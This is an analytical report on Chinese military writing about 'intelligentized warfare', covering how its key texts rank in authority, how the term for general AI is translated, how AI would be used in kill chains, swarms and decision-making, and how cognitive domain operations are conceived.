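# Chinese "intelligentized warfare" doctrine and what it expects from general and specialized AI

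## What is intelligentized warfare, and which Chinese texts define it?

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the Chinese military's term for the form of war it expects once artificial intelligence is used throughout the fighting system, including sensors, headquarters, weapons, supply lines and propaganda. China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), comprises all the armed services and answers to the Chinese Communist Party. PLA officers have written about the idea since about 2016, and Chinese leaders now use much the same vocabulary in plans and speeches.

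Intelligentized warfare is, strictly speaking, closer to military theory than to doctrine, though English-language writers often call it a doctrine. Doctrine is the binding guidance that tells units how to fight. The PLA keeps its operational doctrine secret, so most of what outsiders can read is theory. *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* (Tang, 2026) cites the PLA's official dictionary of military terms, which defines military theory as knowledge about war and defense that comes from practice, guides it and must stand up to it. Intelligentized warfare fits that definition well. It is a set of arguments about future wars, and the PLA may turn some of them into orders and drop others.

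### Mechanization, informatization, intelligentization

Chinese planners describe military modernization in three stages. Mechanization (机械化) equips a force with engines and armor, in the form of tanks, warships and aircraft. Informatization (信息化) adds computers and data links, so that a radar in one place can guide a missile launched from another. Intelligentization (智能化) builds AI into forces and command, so that software takes over some of the recognizing, predicting and choosing. For example, a drone that a pilot steers over a radio link is an informatized weapon, and it becomes intelligentized when it can identify a truck or choose a route by itself.

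The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a standard textbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, names materials, energy and information as the three elements of war. In its account, mechanized wars went to the side that used materials and energy to destroy men and equipment, while informatized wars would go to the side that handled information better, which might paralyze an enemy's chain of command by cyberattack. Iida's *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a 2022 survey from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, traces this argument into the age of AI. Li Minghai, of the PLA's National Defense University, ties each form of war to how people of the time produced things: spears and swords to handcraft, tanks and aircraft to industry, and informatized war to the information industry. On this reasoning, an age in which AI calculates in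 place of the human brain will bring intelligentized war. Li Shijiang and two colleagues at the same university reach the same conclusion from the examples of gunpowder and the steam engine.

This is a weak forecast. Gunpowder and steam remade war, but many other inventions only improved existing ways of fighting. The historical scheme assumes without evidence that AI belongs to the first group.

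Chinese writers also disagree about whether intelligentization is a new stage at all. Wang Li, a researcher at the state-owned defense firm China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, argued in 2017 that it inherits and extends informatization and will change war gradually, by getting more out of mechanized and digital weapons. In 2018, Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College called intelligentized warfare "the highest form of informatized warfare." Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering wrote in 2019 that intelligentized war must be informatized war at a higher level, since AI is a kind of information technology. But he added that AI could also transform war as much as nuclear weapons did, depending on how the technology develops. Iida thinks Li Dapeng's position comes closest to common ground in the debate.

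The disagreement bears on what kind of AI the PLA would need. If Wang is right, many modest systems would be enough, each improving an existing weapon. Li Dapeng's comparison with nuclear weapons depends on progress in AI that nobody could guarantee in 2019.

### How the term reached official documents

The debate grew rapidly after March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Elsa Kania, an American analyst, was among the first to describe the Chinese writing at length in English. Her report *Battlefield Singularity*, published in November 2017 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that AlphaGo's win had strongly impressed PLA thinkers, who saw in it a hint of what machines might do in command. The title comes from the idea in their articles that combat could become too fast for human minds to follow.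 Kania followed this with a paper on command decision-making in December 2018 and testimony in June 2019 to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Iida calls these studies pioneering and praises their use of primary sources. But many of those sources were articles that individual officers and researchers wrote before any defense white paper had used the term, so they are better evidence of what PLA thinkers hoped for than of what the PLA had decided.

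Official language followed in the July 2019 defense white paper, one of the government's occasional public statements of military policy. In the 2015 paper, the government had written that war was evolving toward informatization at a faster pace, and it told the PLA to prepare for "informatized local wars". In the 2019 paper, it kept the point about informatization and added that "intelligentized warfare is on the horizon". That single clause places intelligentized warfare in the future and does not define it.

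The next text was a textbook, the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, published by the National Defense University. The Academy of Military Science had published the 2013 edition under the same title. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) calls the 2020 edition a "decisive doctrinal turn" that makes intelligentized warfare the dominant picture of future conflict. Mayer is probably right that the book marks the topic's arrival in the education of senior officers, but the larger claim is less convincing, because a university textbook does not bind any unit. Mayer also writes that the PLA treats general AI as an extension of intelligentization, but cites a Chinese article from 2024, which cannot show what a 2020 textbook contained.

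In his report to the 20th Party Congress in October 2022, Xi Jinping, who heads both the party and the military, called on the PLA to "accelerate the development of unmanned intelligent combat forces". Few Chinese political texts carry more authority than the leader's report to a congress, which meets every five years. Lower-level officials then have to work out what the report's phrases mean. *Dominating the Battlefield* (Zhao and Su, 2024), an example of this work, was part of a series in the newspaper *People's Navy* that explained Xi's phrase, and intelligentized warfare in general, to naval personnel. The China Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College translated the article.

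In March 2026 China's legislature adopted a five-year plan for the period to 2030. Tang compared its defense chapters with those of the two earlier plans of the Xi era and found several new items, including an "intelligentized military system", unmanned and intelligent warfare, and the development of data resources. In *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to ‘intelligentised' warfare*, an article for the defense publisher Janes, Nishanth P reads the military part of the plan as giving priority to the shift to intelligentized warfare. Tang is less enthusiastic, because much of the language on combat forces carries over from earlier plans, and takes the repetition as a sign that past reforms disappointed the leadership. Repetition alone is weak evidence for that, since Chinese plans repeat earlier language anyway. Tang also points to new regulations on military theory, in force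 since March 1, 2026, which include ways of measuring how much a theory adds to combat effectiveness. This is stronger evidence, since leaders who were satisfied with their theorists' work would have less reason to start measuring it.

On July 30, 2026, Xi told a Politburo study session that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system", repeating a goal that the plan had set four months earlier. That English wording comes from Varma (2026), *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*, an article in the Indian newspaper *The Pioneer*. Xinhua's official report, *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), uses "gradually establish" instead. In the same speech Xi tied other goals to 2027, the PLA's centenary, but the official report gives no date for the intelligent military system.

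Xi named two means of getting there: more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies", and further work on the "network information system", the digital web that ties sensors, commanders and weapons together. Neither is a call for general AI, and the words "artificial intelligence" do not occur in Xinhua's English report of the session. Foreign coverage added them. Varma's headline has Xi asking for more AI, and the article claims that unmanned technologies "broadly mean AI tools". This is wrong, because an unmanned system, such as a remote-controlled boat, need not have any AI in it.

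### What each kind of text can prove

A party congress report carries far more authority than an engineer's journal article, but people who write about Chinese military AI often quote the two side by side, as if both were "the PLA's view".

Speeches by Xi and documents issued in the name of the party or state carry the most authority. They show what the leadership has endorsed and what every service must at least appear to pursue. But they are short and vague, and some are meant for foreign audiences. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that two weeks before the July session, Xi told an international AI conference in Shanghai that AI must always be under human control. He was talking about the governance of AI in general, so it would be a mistake to quote this as a rule for Chinese weapons. A goal in a plan also does not prove that China achieved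 it. Tang points out that every five-year plan contains objectives that China does not fully meet within the five years.

Textbooks from the Academy of Military Science and the National Defense University rank below this. They are good evidence of what the PLA teaches its officers and which ideas are settled enough to teach, but they cannot show that units train or fight that way. They also become outdated. The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* came out two years before ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what PLA strategists think of large language models today.

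*PLA Daily* is the PLA's official newspaper, and foreign readers can easily give its signed articles too much weight. One article shows that a view is permissible, and a run of similar articles suggests that it is common, but neither shows that the PLA has adopted it. The paper also prints contradictory views. In January 2019, Li Minghai wrote there that advances in neural networks might one day let AI make strategic decisions without human involvement. That April, Yuan Yun and two co-authors from the Academy of Military Science wrote there that humans must keep the final say on strategy, however fast AI improves. An analyst who had read only one of these articles could have reported its position as the Chinese view. The same caution applies to a later *PLA Daily* article on general AI and war.

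Technical journals are the least authoritative sources, though they are often the most concrete. They show what engineers are working on and which methods they find promising, but not whether a system ever left the laboratory. Their authors may also have a stake in what they recommend. Wang Li, for example, was working for a military electronics company when he urged China, in *Science & Technology Review*, to concentrate on "disruptive technologies" such as AI.

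No text in this hierarchy gives an official definition of intelligentized warfare that foreign analysts can point to. The definitions that Iida collected all come from individual authors, and they differ. Li Shijiang and colleagues define it as a form of war that rests mainly on "AI technologies and methods", which would cover both a war run by one very capable system and a war fought with ten thousand simple ones. Li Minghai's definition is more demanding. It requires integrated warfare on land and sea, in air and space, and in the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive domains, with intelligent weapons linked by a network of connected devices. Neither definition requires general AI. It is unclear whether the PLA has since settled on its own wording. The edition of the PLA's dictionary that Tang used in 2026 dates from 2011, before the debate began, and a newer definition could well be in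 a document that the PLA does not release.

### One Chinese phrase for two kinds of AI

Specialized AI, or narrow AI, is built or adapted for one kind of task, such as recognizing ships or routing drones. General-purpose AI, such as a large language model, can be used for many tasks but need not match human ability overall. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches or exceeds human ability across most mental tasks, including ones it wasn't built for.

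The Chinese term for specialized AI, 专用人工智能, is clear, but 通用人工智能 can mean either general-purpose AI or AGI. In the second term, 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence" and 通用 means something like "universal" or "for general use". A Chinese speaker could also use 通用 to describe an ordinary tool such as a wrench.

The five-year plan of March 2026, for example, includes the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径 in a passage on civilian technology. "Explore paths for developing artificial general intelligence" and "explore paths for developing general-purpose AI" are equally faithful translations. The first would mean that the Chinese state is pursuing machines that match human beings, while the second would mean that it wants better versions of a product that Chinese companies already sell.

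*China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, shows how much the choice of translation matters. The poster read the phrase as AGI, and a commenter replied that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" was the better translation. The poster also noted that the planners gave the subject less than half a sentence in some 140 pages, and concluded that they probably did not understand what AGI would mean. A simpler explanation is that they meant something more ordinary. Still, the wording gives the AGI reading some support, because "explores paths" suggests a technology that China does not yet have, and the plan mentions general-purpose language models separately.

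Specialists are divided in the same way. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy texts, chose "general purpose AI" for one such translation because Chinese writers who use the phrase usually mean a broadly capable AI, not one that resembles human cognition. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) disagrees and finds AGI in state policy as far back as the 2017 national AI plan. But the characters occur there inside a longer phrase about data-driven mathematical models and theory, which is weak evidence of a national goal. CSET's rule is the safer default, but because it describes only what writers usually mean, it can't establish what the phrase means in any particular sentence.

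A text may define a term and still leave its meaning unclear. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence"). Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* reports that this was the first time a report of a Politburo meeting had promoted it. The state-run *Economic Daily* then explained the term as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Autonomy and creativity suggest AGI, but the definition does not require the system to match a human at anything, and someone could loosely claim all four qualities for a chatbot.

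This is why a count of the phrase proves little. An analyst who always translates it as "AGI" will find that goal throughout Chinese policy, while one who always writes "general-purpose AI" will hardly find it in the same documents. A count also misses authors who describe human-level machines in other words, such as 强人工智能, "strong AI". The Politburo used the phrase in 2023, but the official summary of its April 2025 study session on AI mentioned neither general-purpose AI nor AGI, according to one contribution to DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*. In March 2026 the phrase was in the five-year plan. These three data points are weak evidence that the Chinese leadership adopted AGI as a goal, dropped it and adopted it again. A slower but better test is to read what the author expects the system to do, and whether the argument would still work if the system were merely a good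 language model.

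## How do Chinese strategists expect AI to win battles?

Chinese strategists expect AI to win battles mainly by speeding up a way of fighting that the PLA developed before AI became central to its plans. The PLA aims to break the network that holds an enemy force together by finding the network's weak points and hitting them before the enemy can react. AI is meant to speed up both steps, and most of this work calls for specialized AI. The decision to strike is the hardest part to automate, and any case for more general AI would have to start with that decision.

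### System confrontation

System confrontation (体系对抗) is the Chinese view that modern war pits whole networks of sensors, commanders, weapons and supplies against each other. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018) is a much-used English study of it from RAND, an American research organization that does much of its work for the US military. Its central claim, quoted in The National Interest's *China's New War Strategy Is More About Confusing Enemy Forces*, is that the PLA no longer regards war as "a contest of annihilation between opposing military forces". On this view, an enemy loses when its system stops working, even if most of its troops and weapons survive.

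Wuthnow, an analyst at the US National Defense University, follows Engstrom in dividing such a system into five interdependent parts: command, firepower, information warfare, reconnaissance and support. A missile battery with full magazines can do little once its radar is destroyed and headquarters cannot send it a target, so destroying one radar may be as useful as destroying every launcher that relies on it. Wuthnow adds that, under this theory, the PLA can expect victory only if its own system keeps working in the meantime.

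*Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, an article by Dahm (2020), a retired US Navy intelligence officer, describes two steps. First, the PLA tries to crash the enemy's information networks with missiles as well as jamming and cyberattacks. Then it uses long-range precision weapons to pick off units that can no longer help each other. If the first step goes well enough, the second may hardly be necessary. Dahm thinks American writers on military AI concentrate on the second step, in which machines kill, and so overlook how much Chinese writers care about the first.

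AI has a role in the first step because the networks are so large. The National Interest's *China Has Big Plans to Win the Next War It Fights* describes a demand for "comprehensive dominance" on land, at sea, in the air, in space, in cyberspace, across the radio spectrum and in people's minds. No staff of human officers could follow all of that at once. Dahm argues that only AI will be able to analyze and attack such networks in real time, which is too strong as a general rule. In 1991 the American-led coalition paralyzed Iraq's air defense network in a few days without anything we would now call AI. The claim is more plausible for a network that repairs and rearranges itself during the fight, since a list of targets drawn up in advance would soon be wrong.

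A more serious objection is that the theory depends on the enemy having weak points worth finding. A force with many small sensors and several spare ways to communicate would degrade gradually rather than suddenly collapse. PLA writers know this, because they recommend the same remedy for their own side. In *PLA Daily* in November 2026, Sheng Fei and two co-authors warned that one failed node could bring down a closely linked system. Their article, *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* (roughly, "Understanding how combat systems become intelligent"), recommends a mesh of distributed nodes and pools of shared functions that can survive losses. If American planners take the same advice, their forces will be harder to paralyze.

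### Multi-domain precision warfare

Multi-domain precision warfare (多域精确战) turns system confrontation into a procedure. A network that draws on big data and AI finds the vulnerable points in the enemy's system, and forces from several services then strike those points together. The US Defense Department has described it in its annual reports on the Chinese military since 2022 and calls it a core operational concept of the PLA. Wuthnow uses the label "multi-domain integrated joint ops" for a related idea that the PLA is developing. Both require the PLA to combine data from all its services and use its weapons on a few well-chosen targets.

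A *PLA Daily* article from March 2021 divides a precision strike into four steps: finding and identifying the target, tracking it, striking it, and assessing the damage. Command runs through all four steps, which Western officers call a kill chain. According to the article, unmanned scouts will cover the blind spots of existing reconnaissance, and algorithms will sort what they collect together with material from the open internet. To show what such methods can do, the article credits big-data analysis with finding Osama bin Laden in 2011. This is a poor example because, by most accounts, the CIA found him by tracing his courier, which took years of interrogation, surveillance and human judgement.

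There is still a sound case for combining data. Suppose a satellite photographs some trucks under trees, a listening post picks up short bursts of radio traffic nearby, and a drone films an antenna mast. Each observation alone could mean many things, but together they suggest a headquarters. If the satellite pictures go to one service and the radio intercepts to another, the two services may not combine them in time.

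Zhang and Meng (2026), in *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, a *PLA Daily* article on how AI changes the understanding of a battle, think the basic problem of military intelligence has changed from too little information to too much. Commanders used to guess at what was missing, but now their main task is to discard most of what they have. Zhang and Meng write that algorithms can link data from many domains within seconds or even milliseconds, and can work out an enemy commander's personal habits from large numbers of intercepted messages. Their slogan for the division of labor is 人脑定性、机器定量, which means roughly that people judge what kind of thing is happening while machines measure how much.

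These strategists also advise commanders to stop looking for the best plan, because the battlefield changes every minute and the best plan may be a bad one ten minutes later. They want software to list the options with the odds and drawbacks of each, and the commander to choose one that is good enough and easy to adapt. The advice is sensible, but it depends on the odds being roughly right, and a program can give an option a 70% chance even if it has no data from a comparable war.

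### Why speed matters so much

PLA writers usually explain the value of speed with the OODA loop, an American idea in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. The side that completes this cycle faster keeps presenting the other with situations it has not yet understood. According to a *PLA Daily* article from May 2021, the cycle took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001, ten minutes in Iraq in 2003, and almost no time in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, where drones struck targets as soon as they found them. The writer concludes that war is entering an age of instant kills.

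These numbers are less useful than they look. The drop from three days to ten minutes, a factor of 432, happened between 1991 and 2003, before modern AI existed, and came from data links, satellite navigation and drones. In Nagorno-Karabakh, the gap between seeing and shooting nearly vanished because one aircraft carried both the camera and the missile, and a person on the ground operated both. The series also seems to compare different tasks, since planning a day's air raids for a whole coalition will always take longer than firing one missile from one drone. It does show that informatization made war much faster, but whether AI can do the same depends on which steps are still slow.

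### Targeting as "order dispatch"

The most concrete Chinese description of how AI would work in a strike comes from Gao Kai and Chen Liang, of an air defense brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan. In *PLA Daily* in January 2025, they proposed an "order dispatch" (订单派单) model of targeting. The term is used in ride-hailing and food delivery, where an app sends each customer's order to a suitable driver. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of Chinese writing on the subject, translates the central passage.

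In traditional targeting, planners match weapons to targets beforehand, such as a particular aircraft to a particular radar. If the aircraft breaks down or the radar moves, they have to plan again. Gao and Chen propose that headquarters publish and update a list of targets without assigning weapons to them. A decision-support system then estimates how well each available weapon would perform against each target and how much damage it would do. The system assigns the tasks, connects the units that have to cooperate, and finishes by "autonomously closing the kill chain".

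The middle of this procedure is weapon-target assignment, an old problem in applied mathematics. If weapon *i* destroys target *j* with probability *p*<sub>ij</sub>, and target *j* is worth *V*<sub>j</sub>, the planner wants the pairing with the largest total of *p*<sub>ij</sub> × *V*<sub>j</sub>. In an invented example, a planner has a missile and a drone to use against a radar and a launcher of equal value. The missile has a 90% chance of destroying the radar and an 80% chance of destroying the launcher. The drone's chances are 70% and 20%. An officer who sends the missile to its easiest target, the radar, and the drone to the launcher can expect to destroy 0.9 + 0.2, or 1.1 targets. Swapping them raises this to 0.8 + 0.7, or 1.5. Anyone can work this out for two weapons, but nobody can for 300 weapons from four services, where a computer can find a good answer quickly.

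Assigning weapons to targets doesn't require general AI, or even much learning. It is harder to get the probabilities and target values right. The probabilities depend on whether the drone has correctly recognized a radar and whether that radar is an inflatable decoy. The values are harder to estimate, and if they are wrong, the system will assign weapons to the wrong targets, however efficiently it does so. Under system confrontation, a target's value is what the enemy's network would lose without it, which depends on backups the PLA may not know about.

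It is also unclear which decisions a person would make. Gao and Chen call the software a decision aid, which suggests that an officer approves its choices, but they use the word "autonomously" for both assigning tasks and closing the kill chain. An officer might approve each strike, or approve only the target list and leave the rest to the machine, which would require a much more capable AI. Chinese industry already sells something similar. Singer and Graham (2025), in *New Products Show China’s Quest to Automate Battle*, describe a system from the state arms maker Norinco that tracks targets from drone data, devises strike plans and distributes the firing information.

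### What PLA-linked researchers work on

The RAND review is valuable for its breadth, since one article in *PLA Daily* cannot show where the effort goes. Wang and colleagues read more than 100 research papers and news or opinion articles from January 2024 to July 2025, along with public statements by senior officers. The research came mainly from 16 journals, some published by PLA institutions and the rest AI or defense journals in which PLA researchers often appear. The team sorted this research into four areas. They also found that *PLA Daily* ran one or two articles a month on how AI could strengthen kill chains.

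The largest group of papers covers the separate steps of the kill chain. Researchers are trying to detect small targets, identify radar jamming, classify enemy aircraft by how they fly, clean up underwater images, track ships, and guide missiles in their last seconds of flight. One group at the Air Force Engineering University has worked on predicting what an enemy drone is meant to do, so that defenders don't waste a missile on a decoy. Other papers cover decision support, such as planning fires or deploying forces.

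The second area is combining data across domains, where intelligence systems built for one domain still tend to work in isolation. The third is cooperation among many machines, above all drone swarms. The last is data transmission, meaning more bandwidth, less delay, and links that keep working when an enemy interferes with them. The other three areas depend on it. Wang and colleagues take the number of papers on communication as a sign that the PLA has not solved the problem, which seems right, since engineers seldom write many papers about problems they have already solved.

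Logistics gets less research but more publicity. Units of the army, navy and air force have all reported using AI to manage warehouses, and researchers want to predict how much fuel aircraft will need, when trucks will reach a port, and when a bearing will wear out. Tang Xueqin and colleagues, from the engineering university of the PLA's logistics force, argue that slow supply limits how fast the PLA can strike. They also imagine humanoid robots that carry 3D printers and make spare parts on the battlefield, though they admit that power supply, movement control and unreliable algorithms are obstacles. The warehouse software matters more because it is ordinary, already exists, and resembles what Chinese companies run in their factories.

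Wang and colleagues wrote the review at RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence, so they had good reason to notice any interest in general AI. In the four areas, they mostly found specialized systems for tasks such as ship tracking and fuel forecasting, each with its own data and test of success.

The team states most of the review's limits. Many of the journals don't put full papers online, so the team read only the abstracts of some papers. It found journals by following one source to the next, which can miss whole fields. The papers were too new to judge their importance by citation counts. Journal papers also don't prove that a technology is in use. The team found "only conceptual discussions" of AI that speeds up the OODA loop or coordinates many machines in PLA publications from those 19 months, with no concrete application, whereas it found reports on warehouses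 from units in several regions.

The choice of journals is another reason for caution, since it may partly explain why the team found far more studies of AI in weapons than in logistics. The 16 journals include *Tactical Missile Technology*, *Modern Defense Technology* and *Acta Armamentarii* (roughly "Journal of Armaments"), which publish a great deal about weapons. The finding that PLA researchers work on every step of the kill chain is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on proportions.

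### The decision as bottleneck

Speeding up all but one step of a process saves less time than people expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike takes an hour and has five steps. AI cuts the time of every step by 90% except the decision, which a human officer still makes at the old pace.

| Step | Before (minutes) | After (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Find the target | 10 | 1 |
| Identify and track it | 10 | 1 |
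| Decide whether and how to strike | 20 | 20 |
| Strike | 10 | 1 |
| Assess the damage | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 60 | 24 |

AI has made four of the five steps ten times faster, but the whole process is only two and a half times faster. The decision used to take a third of the time and now takes 83% of it. Even if the other four steps took no time, the strike would still need 20 minutes. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law: the part you can't speed up limits how fast the whole process can be. Cutting the four fast steps by another 90% would save less than four minutes, while halving the decision time would save ten. Better sensors therefore increase the pressure to automate the decision or hurry the officer. Dahm found that Chinese authors were making the same point in general terms by 2020, when they called decision-making the bottleneck of the OODA loop.

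Wang and colleagues argue that existing AI suits observing and orienting, such as spotting and classifying a possible target. Tactical decisions, and the actions that follow from them, may need a robust "world model", which existing models lack. By this they mean a reliable internal picture of how things move, what causes what, and which risks are worth taking for the mission. They conclude that automating the decision steps will probably take "a step change in the quality of AI", though some firing decisions are simple enough for existing systems.

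That judgement describes the models of late 2025, and some of the evidence behind it dates from 2024. Models have improved a great deal since then, especially at long chains of reasoning and at carrying out long software tasks without help, so it would be wrong to repeat in December 2026 that AI can't plan. But progress in software is limited evidence of how AI would perform in combat. A computer can test a program within seconds, while a commander may wait hours to learn whether a target was real, with an enemy trying to deceive him. The step change may already have come for some decisions, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether it has come for tactical ones.

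Recent Chinese writing is more confident about AI's ability to do individual tasks than about its ability to handle the whole chain of decisions. Sheng and his co-authors wrote in November 2026 that algorithms now approach or exceed human performance in recognizing images, planning routes and generating plans. Yet they want human checkpoints along the chain of decisions, and a system that hands over to people whenever its confidence is low. A *PLA Daily* article from December 2026 on the qualities a commander needs (*作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战*) likewise credits algorithms with fast calculation and pattern recognition, but calls human wisdom irreplaceable in decisions. These are partly statements about who should decide, so they are weak evidence of what the writers think machines can do.

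Sheng and colleagues also propose a way to avoid the bottleneck without smarter machines. Commanders would make more of their decisions before the battle by writing common rules of engagement, limits of authority and rules for cooperation. A large number of "micro decision centers" (微决策中心) would then act on those rules without asking for permission. Dahm noticed an older form of this idea, in which the PLA builds command into the design of its systems and plans so that a unit that loses contact still knows what to do.

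In the invented example, suppose that a rule can settle eight targets out of ten in one minute each, and that an officer still needs 20 minutes for each of the other two. The average decision then takes 4.8 minutes, and the average strike time falls from 24 minutes to 8.8 with no advance in AI. But the two hard cases take as long as before, and they may well matter most, since an enemy will try hardest to hide its headquarters. An enemy who guesses the rules can also turn easy cases into hard ones, for instance by parking launchers next to hospitals or making decoys that fit the rules exactly.

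### Swarms and the bet on cheap mass

A swarm is a group of unmanned vehicles that share information and divide up the work, so that one person can direct many of them. Major General Zeng Haiqing, of the Henan Provincial Military District, has described how low-cost drones, ground vehicles and underwater craft could assign each unit a task, slip past defenses and mount a saturation attack together. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology expect unmanned systems to become as numerous as manned ones, and eventually to be the "main actors" in war. In the PLA writing that Iida surveyed, people move back from the front to handle strategy and command campaigns.

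Saturation works because a defense has a fixed number of shots. Suppose a ship has 60 interceptors, each with a 90% chance of hitting. Against 50 drones, the first 50 shots leave about five, and the last ten shots destroy nearly all of those. Against 100 drones, the ship fires all its interceptors and destroys about 54, so about 46 get through. If each drone costs much less than an interceptor, the defender also spends more than the attacker even when it stops every drone.

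Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, two Chinese academics outside the PLA, argued in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (2020), an article on how AI changes the form of war, that AI makes individual units more capable and unmanned ones cheaper, so an army can replace a few large nodes with a loose, shifting network. This suits a country that manufactures as much as China does. Wang and colleagues at RAND cite other RAND work which suggests that AI may favor quantity over quality, and they note that China leads the world in making cheap drones. The strategy relies on large numbers of drones, which AI makes manageable. A swarm needs software to avoid collisions, keep formation, plan routes and share out targets, but putting a very clever model in each drone would raise its price and defeat the purpose.

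Some Chinese writers have based new types of operation on this. Dahm lists four from a *PLA Daily* article of January 2020. In "autonomous swarm attrition warfare", large numbers of machines wear the enemy down, and in "autonomous dormant assault warfare", machines lie hidden near a key point until someone activates them. The other two are highly mobile attack across domains and "cognitive control". Attrition fits badly with system confrontation, which is supposed to make it unnecessary. The two ideas are compatible if the swarm's purpose is to use up the defenses around one important node, but if the PLA simply out-produced its enemy in drones, it would be fighting the older kind of war.

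There is little evidence that swarms work in battle. Wang and colleagues point out that most drones in the war in Ukraine still have human pilots and do not coordinate with each other, and jamming is likely to be worst where a swarm most depends on its communication links. Chinese state television has shown one operator controlling more than 200 drones, but this was a demonstration without an enemy.

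### Algorithmic advantage and mastery of intelligence

If both sides have AI, the advantage depends on whose AI is better and whose improves faster, which is the subject of Chinese writing on algorithmic advantage. Sheng and colleagues describe this competition in terms of evolution. They argue that a traditional force goes to war with more or less fixed abilities, so the balance is largely set before the fighting starts. An intelligentized force keeps changing during the war as it collects data from each fight, updates its algorithms, tests them in simulation and sends them back out. Peacetime learning ("offline evolution") leads directly into wartime learning ("online evolution"), and the longer the war lasts, the more it favors the side that learns faster.

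In a hypothetical example, one side starts with a strength of 100 and improves by 1% a week, while the other starts at 80 and improves by 3%. The second side catches up during the twelfth week and then pulls ahead. So the claim is coherent, and the war in Ukraine, where both sides have changed their drones and jammers every few months, gives it some support. But it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the theory, because a PLA attempt to paralyze its enemy within days would have succeeded or failed long before faster learning made a difference. Algorithmic advantage is best understood as insurance in case the war is long, or as a reason to learn as much as possible before a short one.

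Learning before a war requires data, and exercises are a poor substitute for combat. *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战* (2026), a *PLA Daily* report by Zhang Kejin and two colleagues, describes one attempt to improve them. A brigade of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, used AI to upgrade its training simulator. The simulator now copies the movements of real troops into a digital battlefield, sets an "intelligent" opponent against them, and shows which crews reacted slowly. In a comment printed with the report, Zhang writes that whoever makes better use of AI will hold the key to winning future wars. The brigade's example is more modest than that claim, because the simulator mainly produces better-trained crews, which are a real gain but not the same as algorithms that evolve.

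The most ambitious term in this literature is "mastery of intelligence" (制智权 or 制智能权), where intelligence means the ability to think, not spying. It copies older terms such as command of the sea (制海权) and command of the air (制空权). An April 2020 *PLA Daily* article says that command of sea, air and land dominated the battlefield in the mechanized age, and that mastery of information, cognition and intelligence will dominate it in the informatized age. It claims that whoever has mastery of intelligence can control the battlefield. The article places this mastery in the informatized age rather than a separate intelligentized one, in line with the view that intelligentized war is only a higher form of informatized war.

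A side could achieve "mastery of intelligence" by using thousands of good specialized systems to think faster than its enemy, or by jamming the enemy's systems. The phrase is therefore not necessarily a reason to want the most powerful AI possible, though a reader in Washington might well take it as one. Command of the air, similarly, never required one supreme aircraft. But command of the air is easier to recognize, because both sides can see when one air force flies where it likes while the other's planes stay on the ground. There is no comparable test for mastery of intelligence, because neither side can know how good the other's algorithms are until they meet in combat.

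## What do they expect AI to do to an enemy's beliefs and will to fight?

PLA writers expect AI to make propaganda, intimidation and deception cheaper, more personal and harder to detect, and some think these will decide future wars. The argument comes from system confrontation. Even after its military network collapses, a government still has to decide to surrender, and the sooner the PLA can bring it to that decision, the less the PLA has to destroy. Chinese writers call this cognitive domain operations (认知域作战), meaning actions intended to change what an enemy's leaders, troops and public perceive, believe and are willing to do.

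### From the three warfares to the cognitive domain

The PLA was trying to influence an enemy's beliefs and will to fight long before it took an interest in AI. In the mid-2000s it developed the "three warfares". Public opinion warfare (舆论战) uses the media to win support at home and abroad, psychological warfare (心理战) tries to frighten, mislead or demoralize an enemy, and legal warfare (法律战) uses legal arguments to make China's actions look lawful and the enemy's unlawful. During a blockade of Taiwan, the PLA might show foreign viewers calm streets in Taipei, send Taiwanese soldiers messages that no help is coming, and call the blockade a customs inspection.

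Beauchamp-Mustafaga's 2024 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*, describes cognitive domain operations as an update of the three warfares for the age of AI. Cognitive domain operations have been the PLA's main concept for online influence since the late 2010s. PLA theorists who use the concept divide war into physical, information and cognitive domains. A radar is in the physical domain, the data it sends is in the information domain, and the commander's belief about what is approaching is in the cognitive domain.

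Analysts disagree about how central cognitive operations are to PLA thinking. Mayer reads the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* as making them essential to China's strategy. Beauchamp-Mustafaga says that the researchers who call the cognitive domain the new focus of war do not yet speak for the PLA, and notes that the same textbook lists different new domains: space, computer networks, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology and intelligence. Both could be right, since influence can be essential to strategy without being the main focus of war.

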